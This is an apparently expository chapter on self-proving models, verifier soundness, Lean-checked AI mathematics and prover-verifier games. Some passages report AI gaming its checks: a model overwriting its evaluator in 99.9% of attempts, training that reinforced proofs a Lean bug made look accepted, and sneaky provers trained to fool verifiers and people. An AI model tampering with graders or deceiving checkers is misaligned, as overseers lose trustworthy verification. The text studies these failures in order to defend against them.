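A sound verifier protects training only if the model can't tamper with it. The proof of soundness assumes that the prover can only send messages, but models that write and run code during training may be able to reach the program that grades them. In a study by Wu and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi include, a model that could overwrite its evaluator ended up doing so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the tasks.

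## The experiment on greatest common divisors

Amit and colleagues tried both training methods on computing the greatest common divisor (GCD). The verifier's soundness can be proved mathematically, so the experiment tested only whether a small neural network can learn to write proofs that the verifier accepts.

### The set-up

The network is a GPT-style transformer with eight layers and 6.3 million weights. Amit and colleagues trained it from scratch, using only GCD problems. Each training sequence contains two numbers and their GCD, followed by the Bézout coefficients if the model is also being trained to produce proofs.

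The inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 10,000, drawn log-uniformly, so a number is about as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 1,000 and 10,000. François Charton had earlier trained transformers to compute GCDs without proofs and found that they learn faster from this distribution. The distribution also makes many problems easy. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, one number divides the other in about a quarter of the pairs, which makes the proof trivial. For 7 and 91, for example, the GCD is 7 and the coefficients are 1 and 0.

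The model reads and writes numbers in base 210, a choice that also follows Charton. For example, 212 becomes the two digits 1 and 2, because 212 = 1·210 + 2. Since 210 = 2·3·5·7, the last digit of a number shows whether 2, 3, 5 or 7 divides it, just as the last decimal digit shows whether 2 or 5 does.

Training with Transcript Learning (TL) took 100,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each, or about 100 million sequences. The appendix lists a dataset of about 10 million, so the model went through it roughly ten times. (The main text gives about 1 million for all experiments, which seems to fit only the shorter runs.) A run took about 75 minutes on one Nvidia A10G graphics processor. Amit and colleagues then tested each model on 1,000 pairs held out of the training set.

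### Results

| Training | Correctness | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only (baseline) | 99.8% | none |
| TL | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| TL, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated TL | 98.6% | 96.0% |

RLVF is Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, and annotated TL adds intermediate steps of the Euclidean algorithm to the training transcripts.

Learning to prove made the answers slightly worse. The baseline got 2 of the 1,000 test pairs wrong and the TL model got 12 wrong, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The paper doesn't explain why this happened, but a network of fixed size may have to divide its capacity between answers and proofs.

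Annotation greatly improved the proofs but not the answers, which the model writes before the intermediate steps.

With a sample of 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about three percentage points for the 60.3% and about one for the 96.0%. The differences in verifiability are far larger than these margins, but the differences in correctness among the three self-proving models are too small to be meaningful. An earlier version of the paper and Paradise's 2026 lecture both give 96.7% for annotated TL, which is also within the margin of error.

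### What a user would see

Because the soundness error is zero, the verifier rejects every wrong answer. The numbers of right and wrong answers among the rejected ones follow by subtraction:

| Out of 1,000 questions | Accepted, all correct | Rejected but correct | Rejected and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL | 603 | 385 | 12 |
| TL, then RLVF | 783 | 206 | 11 |
| Annotated TL | 960 | 26 | 14 |

With plain TL, the verifier rejects 39.7% of the answers, although only 1.2% are wrong. About 97% of the rejected answers are therefore correct. A user who knows these figures would be 98.8% confident in an answer before the check and still 97% confident after a rejection, so a rejection provides almost no information.

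With annotated TL, the verifier rejects only 4.0% of the answers, and about a third of those are wrong. A rejection now lowers the user's confidence from 98.6% to about 65%. The verifier is the same program in both cases, but its rejections mean more when the model rarely fails to prove a correct answer. (The figure of 65% is rough, since it depends on only 14 wrong answers.)

The baseline gives more correct answers than any of the self-proving models, 998 out of 1,000, but the user has no way to tell which two are wrong. Annotated TL gives the user 960 answers that are certainly correct and leaves 40 questions unresolved. This is preferable if a wrong answer would do a lot of harm and the user has another way to answer the remaining questions. For GCDs, the user can run the Euclidean algorithm. For a problem that only the model can solve, they would have to ask again or do without an answer.

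### The cost of learning from the verifier

The RLVF experiment was a single run of four million iterations. It took one month and four days on the same machine, about 650 times as long as a run of annotated TL, and reached a lower verifiability than annotated TL did. The model made 2,048 attempts per iteration, or about 8 billion in total, although there are only 100 million ordered pairs of numbers up to 10,000.

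A cold start can't explain the slow progress, because even if the model began with a verifiability of 40%, the first batches contained about 800 accepted transcripts each. RLVF without a baseline takes noisy steps, which may be part of the reason, but Amit and colleagues did not test variants.

The paper also gives inconsistent figures for this run. RLVF raised verifiability from 60.3% to 78.3% according to the table of results, but from 40% to 79.3% according to the text. The caption of a graph puts the starting model at 48%. The final values differ by only ten test pairs, which chance could easily produce, but the starting values are too far apart for that. They may belong to models from different stages of TL, though the paper doesn't identify the models.

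An earlier version of the paper doesn't resolve this, but it suggests that Amit and colleagues added the run later, because it gives the total running time of all experiments as about 40 hours, and the TL runs alone account for that. The table of results in Paradise's lecture omits RLVF.

The gain is between 18 and 39 percentage points, depending on the starting value. All the figures support the claim that a model can get better at proving its answers by practising against the verifier, without further transcripts from an honest prover. They don't give a reliable estimate of how much better, especially since there was only one run.

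### More intermediate steps

Amit and colleagues also ran two ablations, experiments that vary one part of a method to measure its effect. The first varied T, the number of steps of the Euclidean algorithm that the model writes before its proof. The paper illustrates the format with the inputs 46 and 39, in base 10 and with T = 3:

| Part of the transcript | Numbers | Tokens | Does the verifier use it? |
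|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 46, 39 | 8 | yes |
| Answer | 1 | 3 | yes |
| First step | 1, 46, 1 | 10 | no |
| Second step | 0, 39, 5 | 10 | no |
| Third step | 1, 7, 1 | 9 | no |
| Proof | −11, 13 | 8 | yes |

Each step consists of a coefficient of 46, a remainder and a quotient. Every number takes one token for its sign, one for each digit and one to mark its end and its role. The model writes 40 tokens in this example, 29 of which are working notes that the extractor removes. When the Euclidean algorithm needs fewer than T steps, the training data repeat the last step to fill the remaining places.

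Amit and colleagues compared T = 0, which is plain TL, with values of T from 3 to 7, and trained three models for each value. Verifiability rose as T increased.

Amit and colleagues then checked whether the models had merely learned to carry out the steps in writing. The Euclidean depth of a pair is the number of intermediate steps the algorithm needs. A model that can only work by writing out the steps, and has room for T of them, will fail on every pair with a greater depth. Its verifiability can't exceed the share of pairs with depth at most T, which they estimated from 100,000 random pairs. Every trained model exceeded this bound.

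For 46 and 39, a model with T = 3 has to jump from the remainder 7 straight to the coefficients −11 and 13. The models beat the bound, so they must have made such jumps correctly on at least some pairs. They may compute the missing steps in the layers of the network, or they may have learned shortcuts for common kinds of pairs. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Amit and colleagues say that the models "generalize beyond annotations", and the models do go further than the written steps. But the training data included pairs that needed more than T steps, together with their correct final coefficients, so the models had many examples of getting from the written steps to those coefficients. The result is not evidence that a model trained only on pairs needing few steps could prove its answers for pairs needing more.

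### The choice of base

The second ablation varied the base in which the model writes its numbers. Charton had found that transformers compute GCDs more accurately when the base has many different prime factors. To test whether this also holds for proofs, Amit and colleagues trained models with plain TL in 68 bases between 2 and 1,386, with 17 bases for each number of distinct prime factors from one to four. For example, 128 has one distinct prime factor (2), and 210 has four (2, 3, 5 and 7).

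Average verifiability rose with the number of prime factors, but only by a few percentage points. The error margins of the four groups did not overlap. Amit and colleagues attribute the small effect to short training. These models learned from a dataset a tenth the size of the one used in the main experiments, and each run took about 15 minutes.

The prime factors may not account for the whole difference. The smallest number with four distinct prime factors is 210, so numbers up to 10,000 have at most two digits in every base in that group. Bases with a single prime factor can be much smaller, and 10,000 has 14 digits in base 2. Shorter transcripts give the model fewer chances to make a mistake. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of divisibility.

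Both ablations suggest that a model's verifiability depends heavily on how its developers present the problem. Plain TL in base 210 left nearly two-fifths of the answers unproved, although the data contained a valid proof for every training pair. The network was large enough to do much better, as it did with annotations.

### What the experiment leaves untested

The experiment shows that a small transformer can learn to answer a question and prove its answer at the same time. However, the case is favourable because the honest prover is a fast algorithm that can generate as many transcripts as needed, the numbers have at most five digits, and the proof is a single message of two integers.

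The most important gap is that the experiment doesn't test any proof with several rounds. In the GCD protocol, the verifier sends no queries, so the model only has to learn one suitable proof for each input. In the sumcheck protocol, the right reply depends on random numbers that the verifier just chose. If these numbers come from a large range, the same query will almost never have appeared in training, so the model has to compute its reply. A long interaction also gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

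Because the soundness error is zero, there were no lucky acceptances for RLVF to reinforce and no need to repeat the protocol, so the experiment doesn't show how either would affect a trained model. It also doesn't test the relaxed definition for approximate answers, or RLVF on a model that starts with almost no ability to prove anything.

The test pairs also came from the same distribution as the training pairs, although Amit and colleagues recommend testing on other inputs as well. One simple test would draw the numbers uniformly from 1 to 10,000. About 90% of them would then be 1,000 or more, compared with about a quarter in the experiment, and the verifier might reject many more correct answers.

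The convergence theorem for TL also remains untested. Amit and colleagues varied the length of the proof for the same problem only by adding annotations.

The main experiment would be easy to repeat, since Amit and colleagues have published their code, data and models, and a TL run takes little more than an hour. In his March 2026 lecture, Paradise mentions neither a replication nor a version with several rounds, and he presents the results from May 2024 under the heading "Ancient Experiments". He lists Tülu 3 and four projects from 2025, including Med-RLVR and RLVR-World, under a heading about RLVF's path from theory to practice, but none of these later projects repeats the GCD experiment. In the paper, Amit and colleagues name larger experiments as the next step towards practical use. Paradise's plans include self-proving models for sound verifiers based on Lean, a programming language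 in which a computer can check mathematical proofs.

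## Current systems that attach machine-checked proofs to their answers

The verifier for greatest common divisors (GCDs) can check only one kind of claim. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs of any claim that can be stated in its language, including most mathematical claims and claims about how computer programs behave. Many AI systems that prove their answers use the proof assistant Lean, in which statements and proofs are both written as code.

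### One verifier for many questions

A person or a model first writes the claim as a formal statement. For example, the claim that 53 is the GCD of 212 and 159 becomes `Nat.gcd 212 159 = 53`. The prover then writes a proof, usually as a list of commands called tactics, such as "simplify both sides" or "use induction on n". Lean runs the tactics to build a complete proof with every inference written out. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, then checks each inference against a fixed set of logical rules, such as the rule that B follows from a proof of A and a proof that A implies B.

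Only the kernel has to be correct, because it rejects any faulty inference, even if a tactic has bugs or a language model chose the tactics. Lean's mathematical library has a tactic that proves the value of a GCD by computing Bézout coefficients, so the certificate from the GCD experiment also works in Lean's much more general proof format.

A Lean proof is a single message, and the kernel that checks it uses no randomness. If the logical rules are consistent and the kernel applies them correctly, the soundness error is zero. The checking time depends on the proof, not on how long it took to find. Completeness is weaker than in Amit and colleagues' definition, because some true statements have no proof in Lean.

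Amit and colleagues describe a verifier as tailored to one ground truth F*. With Lean, the ground truth is part of the input, because the formal statement defines what counts as correct. To cover a new kind of question, someone has to write new definitions, but not a new checking program with its own proof of soundness. Amit and colleagues note that earlier models trained to write proofs in the proof languages Lean, Coq and Metamath fit their definition of self-proving models for specific proof systems.

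### One prover for many verifiers

The GCD model can satisfy only one verifier. Paradise hopes for a single model that would work with every verifier in some class. This model would receive the question x and the verifier V, give an answer y, and prove to V that y is correct.

A general Lean prover achieves part of this. Its prompt contains the definition of a correct answer, so one model can handle both number theory and sorting programs. But it does so by replacing many verifiers with a single verifier that checks many statements. Paradise's class could also include verifiers that send random challenges over several rounds, as in the sumcheck protocol, and learning to write Lean proofs doesn't teach a model to answer those. Paradise and Thomas Bourgeat intend to use special-purpose languages for the Lean-based verifiers Paradise plans.

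### Provers trained on Lean's verdict

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, was trained by reinforcement learning on millions of formal statements. It searched for proofs, and training reinforced the ones that Lean accepted. DeepMind tested it on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem competition for school students. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, though some took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours in total. It found no proof for the two combinatorics problems, and a separate system solved the geometry problem.

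Later provers improved quickly. PutnamBench contains more than 650 formalised problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. In April 2025 DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had proved 49 of them, or about 7%. In December 2025 ByteDance reported 88% for Seed-Prover 1.5. These figures come close to measuring verifiability, except that a system may make hundreds of attempts at each problem and needs only one to pass. When all attempts fail, the user can't tell whether the statement is false or is true but too hard for the model to prove. The user can also ask the model to prove the negation, and a proof of that would settle the question.

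In 2026, researchers began applying provers to open problems. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, present formal proofs as a remedy for the unreliability of language models and describe their study as the first large-scale test of the method on open problems. AxiomProver, a system built by the start-up Axiom, has in some cases gone from an open research problem to a complete machine-checked proof in about 24 hours, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

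General-purpose models can now do this too. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results, with Lean proofs, on problems that had been open for at least a decade. In *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, OpenAI attributes the mathematical arguments to the model. Its staff helped to formalise the proofs, and they take responsibility for the proofs' correctness. Willison (2026) reports the company's claim that it spent less than $2,000 on each problem, but notes that it did not say how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without success.

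A month later OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions, and the proof describes a case in which the solution "blows up". The model took about 88 hours to solve the problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the proof, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Formalisation used to be the slow part, but The Week's *The controversy over OpenAI's maths miracle* cites a New Scientist report that an AI model formalised Fermat's last theorem in 11 days.

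These successes show what the best systems can prove, but not how often they succeed.

### Programs that come with proofs

The same method works for software. A user specifies what a program must do, and the model writes both the program and a proof that the program meets the specification on every input. For sorting, the specification must require that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. A proof then covers every possible list, whereas tests cover only the lists tried.

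Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 such specifications in September 2025. They called the task "vericoding", and found that off-the-shelf language models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny is a programming language with built-in verification, and Verus is a verifier for Rust. Each language had a different set of tasks, so the rates don't reflect only the difficulty of the languages. Dafny and Verus also pass most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, so the model only has to add hints, such as a property that stays true each time a loop repeats. In Lean the model usually has to write much more of the proof. But users of Dafny and Verus have to trust the solver and the software around it, which is far larger than Lean's kernel.

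When a proof fails, the checker typically reports the condition it could not establish, but the program may still be correct. In Verina, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean from mid-2025, the best general-purpose model wrote correct programs for more than 60% of the tasks but completed fewer than 5% of the proofs on a single attempt. Most of its correct programs would have reached the user without a proof, much like the correct answers that the GCD verifier rejected. Both benchmarks predate the models of 2026, and models have made progress in mathematics since then, so the benchmark figures probably understate what current systems can do.

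### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. They form 372 families of related results, and a family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that a typical result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

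Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. If each family has one main result, we calculate that about 156 results have a checked proof and 216 do not. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI planned to publish more formalisations as they became available. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the figure at about 42% at the end of November.

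OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors. The first errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs and correct claims. These 17 manuscripts make up about 2.4% of the release, but the true share of faulty manuscripts may be much higher, because mathematicians had hardly begun to read them.

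Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. According to Infobae, he found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

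His suggestion would have applied the main rule of self-proving models, which is to rely only on answers the verifier accepts. OpenAI instead published accepted and unchecked answers together. Readers can rely on the formalised theorems after checking what they state, but have to read the other manuscripts at least as closely as any unreviewed paper. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other authors better than he had seen before.

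The release also doesn't show how often the model can prove its answers. OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems (about 9%, or about 4% for results with a Lean proof) doesn't give a success rate. Sutherland has asked the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

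On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. People outside that process have the announced answer but not the proof, so the proof can't help them.

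### When the written proof differs from the checked one

A manuscript with a Lean proof contains two arguments, one for people and one for the kernel. Lean checks only the second. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show with a school-level example how the two can differ. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are non-negative. At x = 0 this product is −1, while p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which proves the theorem. Asked to write the wrong argument in Lean, the model found the right factorisation and returned a valid proof. The theorem is true and Lean was right to accept it, but a user who took this as confirmation of the original argument would be mistaken.

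Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One step inverts a directional derivative of a function F and must limit how rough the result is. According to the paper, bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of F are enough to bound the first m derivatives of the result, but the closest Lean theorem requires bounds on the first m + 5.

The difference comes from how the two proofs add up an infinite series. The function F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k, and reversing the derivative can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|. Four extra derivatives provide a factor of (1 + |k|)⁻⁴, which leaves (1 + |k|)⁻³. The sum of these terms over all frequencies is finite in two dimensions, so the paper's argument needs only four extra derivatives. The Lean proof uses a series with the exponent 4 instead of 3, so it needs one more derivative and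 proves a weaker estimate than the paper's.

Another estimate, on pressure, differs between the paper and the Lean code in both form and proof. The Lean bound depends on an additional quantity and doesn't imply the paper's bound. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code can't show that the written proof is right, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong.

OpenAI has confirmed the mismatch, which the researchers noticed after two weeks of detailed checking, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. Anders Hansen told Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code represents a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs.

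How much this matters depends on what the user wants. Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the written paper if the formal statement is right. For that user, the paper is like the annotations in the GCD experiment, which the verifier never saw. But the formal proof doesn't guarantee the estimate with m + 4 derivatives, so a mathematician who wants to reuse that estimate in other work must check the written argument.

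Mathematicians also read proofs to learn why a theorem is true. Several mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof was correct but could learn little from it. Soundness does not help here, since a proof can pass the kernel's check and still be almost unreadable.

### When the formal statement is not the intended one

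Even a reader who ignores the written argument has to know what the formal statement means. For example, in November 2025 Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 in an online collection of Paul Erdős's mathematical problems. The proof was correct, but it turned out to settle an easier version of the problem than the one mathematicians had found hard.

The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of powers of given bases, using each power at most once. The bases can be any set of numbers, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(base − 1) add up to at least 1. For example, 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

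In the formalised version, 1 counts as a power of every base, because any number to the power 0 is 1. The available numbers are then 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on, and a short argument shows that they are enough:

1. Go through the powers in increasing order, and let N be the next one.
2. The powers of 3 used so far add up to at least (N − 1)/2, those of 4 to at least (N − 1)/3, and those of 7 to at least (N − 1)/6. The total T is therefore at least N − 1.
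3. Suppose the earlier powers can make every number from 0 to T. Adding N to each of these sums gives every number from N to N + T. Since N is at most T + 1, there is no gap between the two ranges.
4. Repeating this step covers every whole number.

A harder version, from a 1996 paper that Erdős wrote with three colleagues, leaves out the smallest powers. Without the three 1s, the sequence starts 3, 4, 7, 9, and no sum of these equals 5 or 6. A proof then has to show that such gaps eventually stop, and the argument above no longer works. Erdős had stated the problem in more than one form, so the slip did not begin with Lean or the model. The kernel could not detect the slip because both versions are legitimate statements.

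Like the hospital's rules for its rota, a software specification can omit a requirement. If it requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification.

The standard remedy is semantic review, which *AI for Mathematics* defines as human checking of whether a formal statement or proof captures the intended mathematics. It takes much less work than reviewing the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's ten results from August come in a 249-page document. A reader who trusts Lean has to review only the formal statements to find out whether the theorems are true. But a statement can depend on many definitions, which the reviewer also has to understand. One useful test of a new definition is to prove simple facts about it. If a definition of the GCD does not give 53 for 212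 and 159, it is wrong.

No program can take over this review in every case. A faithful translation requires resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose, and Bastounis and colleagues prove that this is harder than any problem in a standard hierarchy of unsolvable problems, including the question of whether an arbitrary program stops. Their result applies only to a method that would work for all texts, so a mathematician can still check one short statement, and a model may still usually translate well.

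### When the checking software has a flaw

The soundness of Lean's logic doesn't rule out bugs in the code that implements it. The kernel is small partly to make such bugs easier to find, but users normally see only the messages of the much larger program around it. That program must correctly report whether the kernel accepted the proof.

A missing step is the simplest case. Lean users can write `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof, and Lean accepts the rest provisionally, with a warning. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* notes that OpenAI's ten proofs from August contain no `sorry`. Counting uses of `sorry` is helpful, but it relies on the software reporting every gap.

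In 2025, a bug in the proof checker Lean made incomplete proofs from a DeepSeek model look accepted. The smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 7 billion weights, appeared to prove 13 PutnamBench problems that the version with 671 billion weights had missed. DeepSeek at first presented this as an unexpected skill, since many of the proofs shared an unusual technique. Lean users then found that the technique triggered the bug, which was not in Lean's logical rules. The version of Lean that DeepSeek used could fail to display an error for an incomplete proof. The model had learned from Lean's reported results, so training could reinforce proofs that only looked accepted. Newer versions of Lean report the error.

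Users can protect themselves by rechecking a finished proof with different software. Lean can list every assumption a theorem depends on, including any unfinished steps, even if `sorry` doesn't appear in the proof text. The tool lean4checker runs the stored proof through the kernel again without rerunning the tactics that produced it. Lean can also export a proof to a file for an independent checker such as nanoda, which is written in another programming language. An invalid proof would then pass both checks only if both programs had bugs that let it through.

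The statement needs checking as well as the proof, because a model could redefine a term in the file it writes and then prove something trivial about it. Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, takes the intended statement from a separate file that the user trusts. It checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement, uses only permitted assumptions and is accepted by Lean's kernel. The user still has to write or at least read the trusted file.

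## What is lost when the verifier is a model or a person

Nobody knows how to write a program that reliably judges whether an essay is well argued or whether code matches a description in English, so researchers use a neural network or a person as the verifier for such questions. Both can handle ordinary language, but neither comes with a proof of soundness. A network's rule for accepting answers is spread over millions of weights that nobody knows how to analyse, and nobody has a mathematical description of a person to analyse.

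### Prover–verifier games

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed training the verifier and the prover together. For each yes-or-no question, the prover, a neural network, reads the input and sends a message. The verifier, a weaker network, reads both and outputs a probability that the answer is "yes". The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier gives to "yes", whatever the correct answer is. The two networks therefore cooperate when the answer is "yes", which encourages completeness, and compete when it is "no", which encourages soundness.

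In one task, each input is a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares containing a single plus sign, and the question is whether the plus has a particular colour. The verifier can inspect only part of the grid, so it needs a location from the prover. After training, the prover sent the position of the plus when the answer was "yes". When the answer was "no", it sent the position of the most similar-looking patch, which the verifier checked and rejected.

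The outcome depends on which player commits to a strategy first. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player has a reason to change. If one player moves first, it chooses its strategy knowing that the other will then pick the best response. Anil and colleagues worked out which orders of play lead to a sound and complete proof system:

| Who commits first | Is every equilibrium a sound and complete proof system? | Is every sound and complete proof system an equilibrium? |
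|---|---|---|
| The prover | no | no |
| The verifier | yes | yes |
| Neither (simultaneous play) | no | yes |

Paradise gives the same six answers in his slides but omits the paper's condition that the verifier must choose its strategy before it sees the input. Without that condition, the verifier can pick "always answer yes" or "always answer no", whichever is right for that input, and ignore the prover.

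A prover that commits to a strategy before the verifier does gets its lowest loss by sending messages that reveal nothing about the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" half the time, and the prover's loss is the negative natural log of the probability the verifier gives to "yes". If the prover commits to sending good evidence whenever it exists, the verifier learns that missing evidence means "no". If the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 with evidence and 0.01 without, the prover's average loss is (0.01 + 4.61)/2 = 2.31. If the prover sends the same message every time, the verifier's best option is to give "yes" a probability of 0.5, and the prover's loss is only 0.69.

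A verifier that commits first can decide to accept only evidence it can check. The prover's best response is to supply such evidence wherever it exists. If the verifier can represent a sound and complete rule, the game has no other equilibrium, because a verifier with any worse rule would gain by switching to this one.

With simultaneous play, the networks can get stuck with a verifier that ignores all messages and a prover that sends noise, because neither gains by changing its behaviour alone.

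In their experiments, Anil and colleagues nevertheless looked for equilibria of the simultaneous game, because the calculations for a verifier that moves first are often too demanding. They then tested the result by freezing the verifier and attacking it. On the plus-sign task, they trained the prover further, and the frozen verifier still rejected every false "yes". When they optimised the messages directly, it rejected 99% of them. A verifier that had trained with a purely cooperative prover rejected none. (The paper's tables label these figures "precision", but a verifier that accepts every true case can't have a precision of 0. The captions call them specificity, the share of "no" cases rejected, which fits.)

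Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier might accept some false proofs that are hard to find. Only a proof of soundness could rule that out.

### What the equilibrium results assume

Hammond and Adam-Day prove in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the result for a verifier that moves first depends on restrictions in the original game, such as requiring the prover to always send the same message for the same input. If these restrictions are relaxed, an equilibrium may not be a valid proof system, and vice versa.

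Another proposed game lets the players exchange several messages and bases each player's loss on the worst input instead of the average. If a prover can always fool the verifier on one input in 10,000, the verifier's average loss is very low, but its worst-case loss is as high as possible. In this game, the approximate equilibria with the verifier moving first are exactly the valid proof systems.

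This makes the networks harder to train. A finite set of examples gives an estimate of the average loss, but the worst input may not be among them. The verifier's training also has to account for how the prover will respond to each change in the verifier. The theorem therefore describes what perfect training would achieve, and a developer cannot confirm that a real training run has achieved it.

Hammond and Adam-Day tested several protocols on two tasks. In the simpler one, the verifier had to decide whether two small graphs were the same apart from the names of their points. It became nearly perfect at recognising matching graphs when it could question the prover and get replies, but did not improve when the prover sent only a single message. A good strategy is to pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other, which the verifier cannot do in the single-message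 protocol.

The harder task was to judge whether a Python program met a description in English. For each problem, GPT-4o-mini inserted a subtle bug into one of two human solutions, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. The best protocols improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11% compared with a verifier trained alone. They also reduced the share of programs that the verifier judged wrongly in all ten of its attempts.

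Some of this gain may come from a weak baseline, the verifier trained alone. When the researchers changed the training so that the correct answer sometimes replaced the verifier's guess, this baseline became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little. The researchers also trained for average rather than worst-case performance. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods do not guarantee safety, and that the training teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

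### Helpful and sneaky provers

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI used the same idea to make a language model's reasoning easier for people to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, worked with school mathematics problems whose answers they knew. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training alternated between two phases:

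1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned to play two roles, depending on its prompt. In the helpful role it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky solutions changed between rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round contains the error 5 · 9 = 36. One from the third round gives Shawna's age as 3 · 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 · 15 = 75. Its arithmetic is correct, but it is based on a misreading of the question.

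Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people could check the solutions by giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. When the prover was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors made nearly twice as many errors as they did on the original model's solutions. When the helpful prover was trained with the verifier, the contractors judged its solutions about as well as the original model's.

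OpenAI reports that the method improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone did. The final accuracy was about 60%, compared with 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

Their definition of soundness is weaker than the one for self-proving models because it covers only provers of the same kind as the helpful one. They tested the verifier against only three attacks, each a different way of training a new sneaky prover from scratch, and counted the steps each needed to fool it. After the first round of training, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood all three for 8,000 steps. Two of the attacks kept fooling a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute until the last of the five rounds. Training made the verifiers harder to fool, but these tests don't show that fooling them is impossible.

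The sneaky prover also became better at fooling people. In a pilot study, the contractors judged its solutions less accurately from round to round, although Kirchner and colleagues say the study had design flaws. The method also needs known correct answers throughout training, so it has not been tried on the questions for which a learned verifier would be most useful.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

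Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the prover's work between two models. A solver is trained only to get the right answer, and then its weights are frozen. A translator rewrites each solution in a form the verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it, and writes convincing arguments for wrong answers. Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier moves first, the equilibria of this game are exactly the cases where the translator keeps every answer and the proofs are sound and complete.

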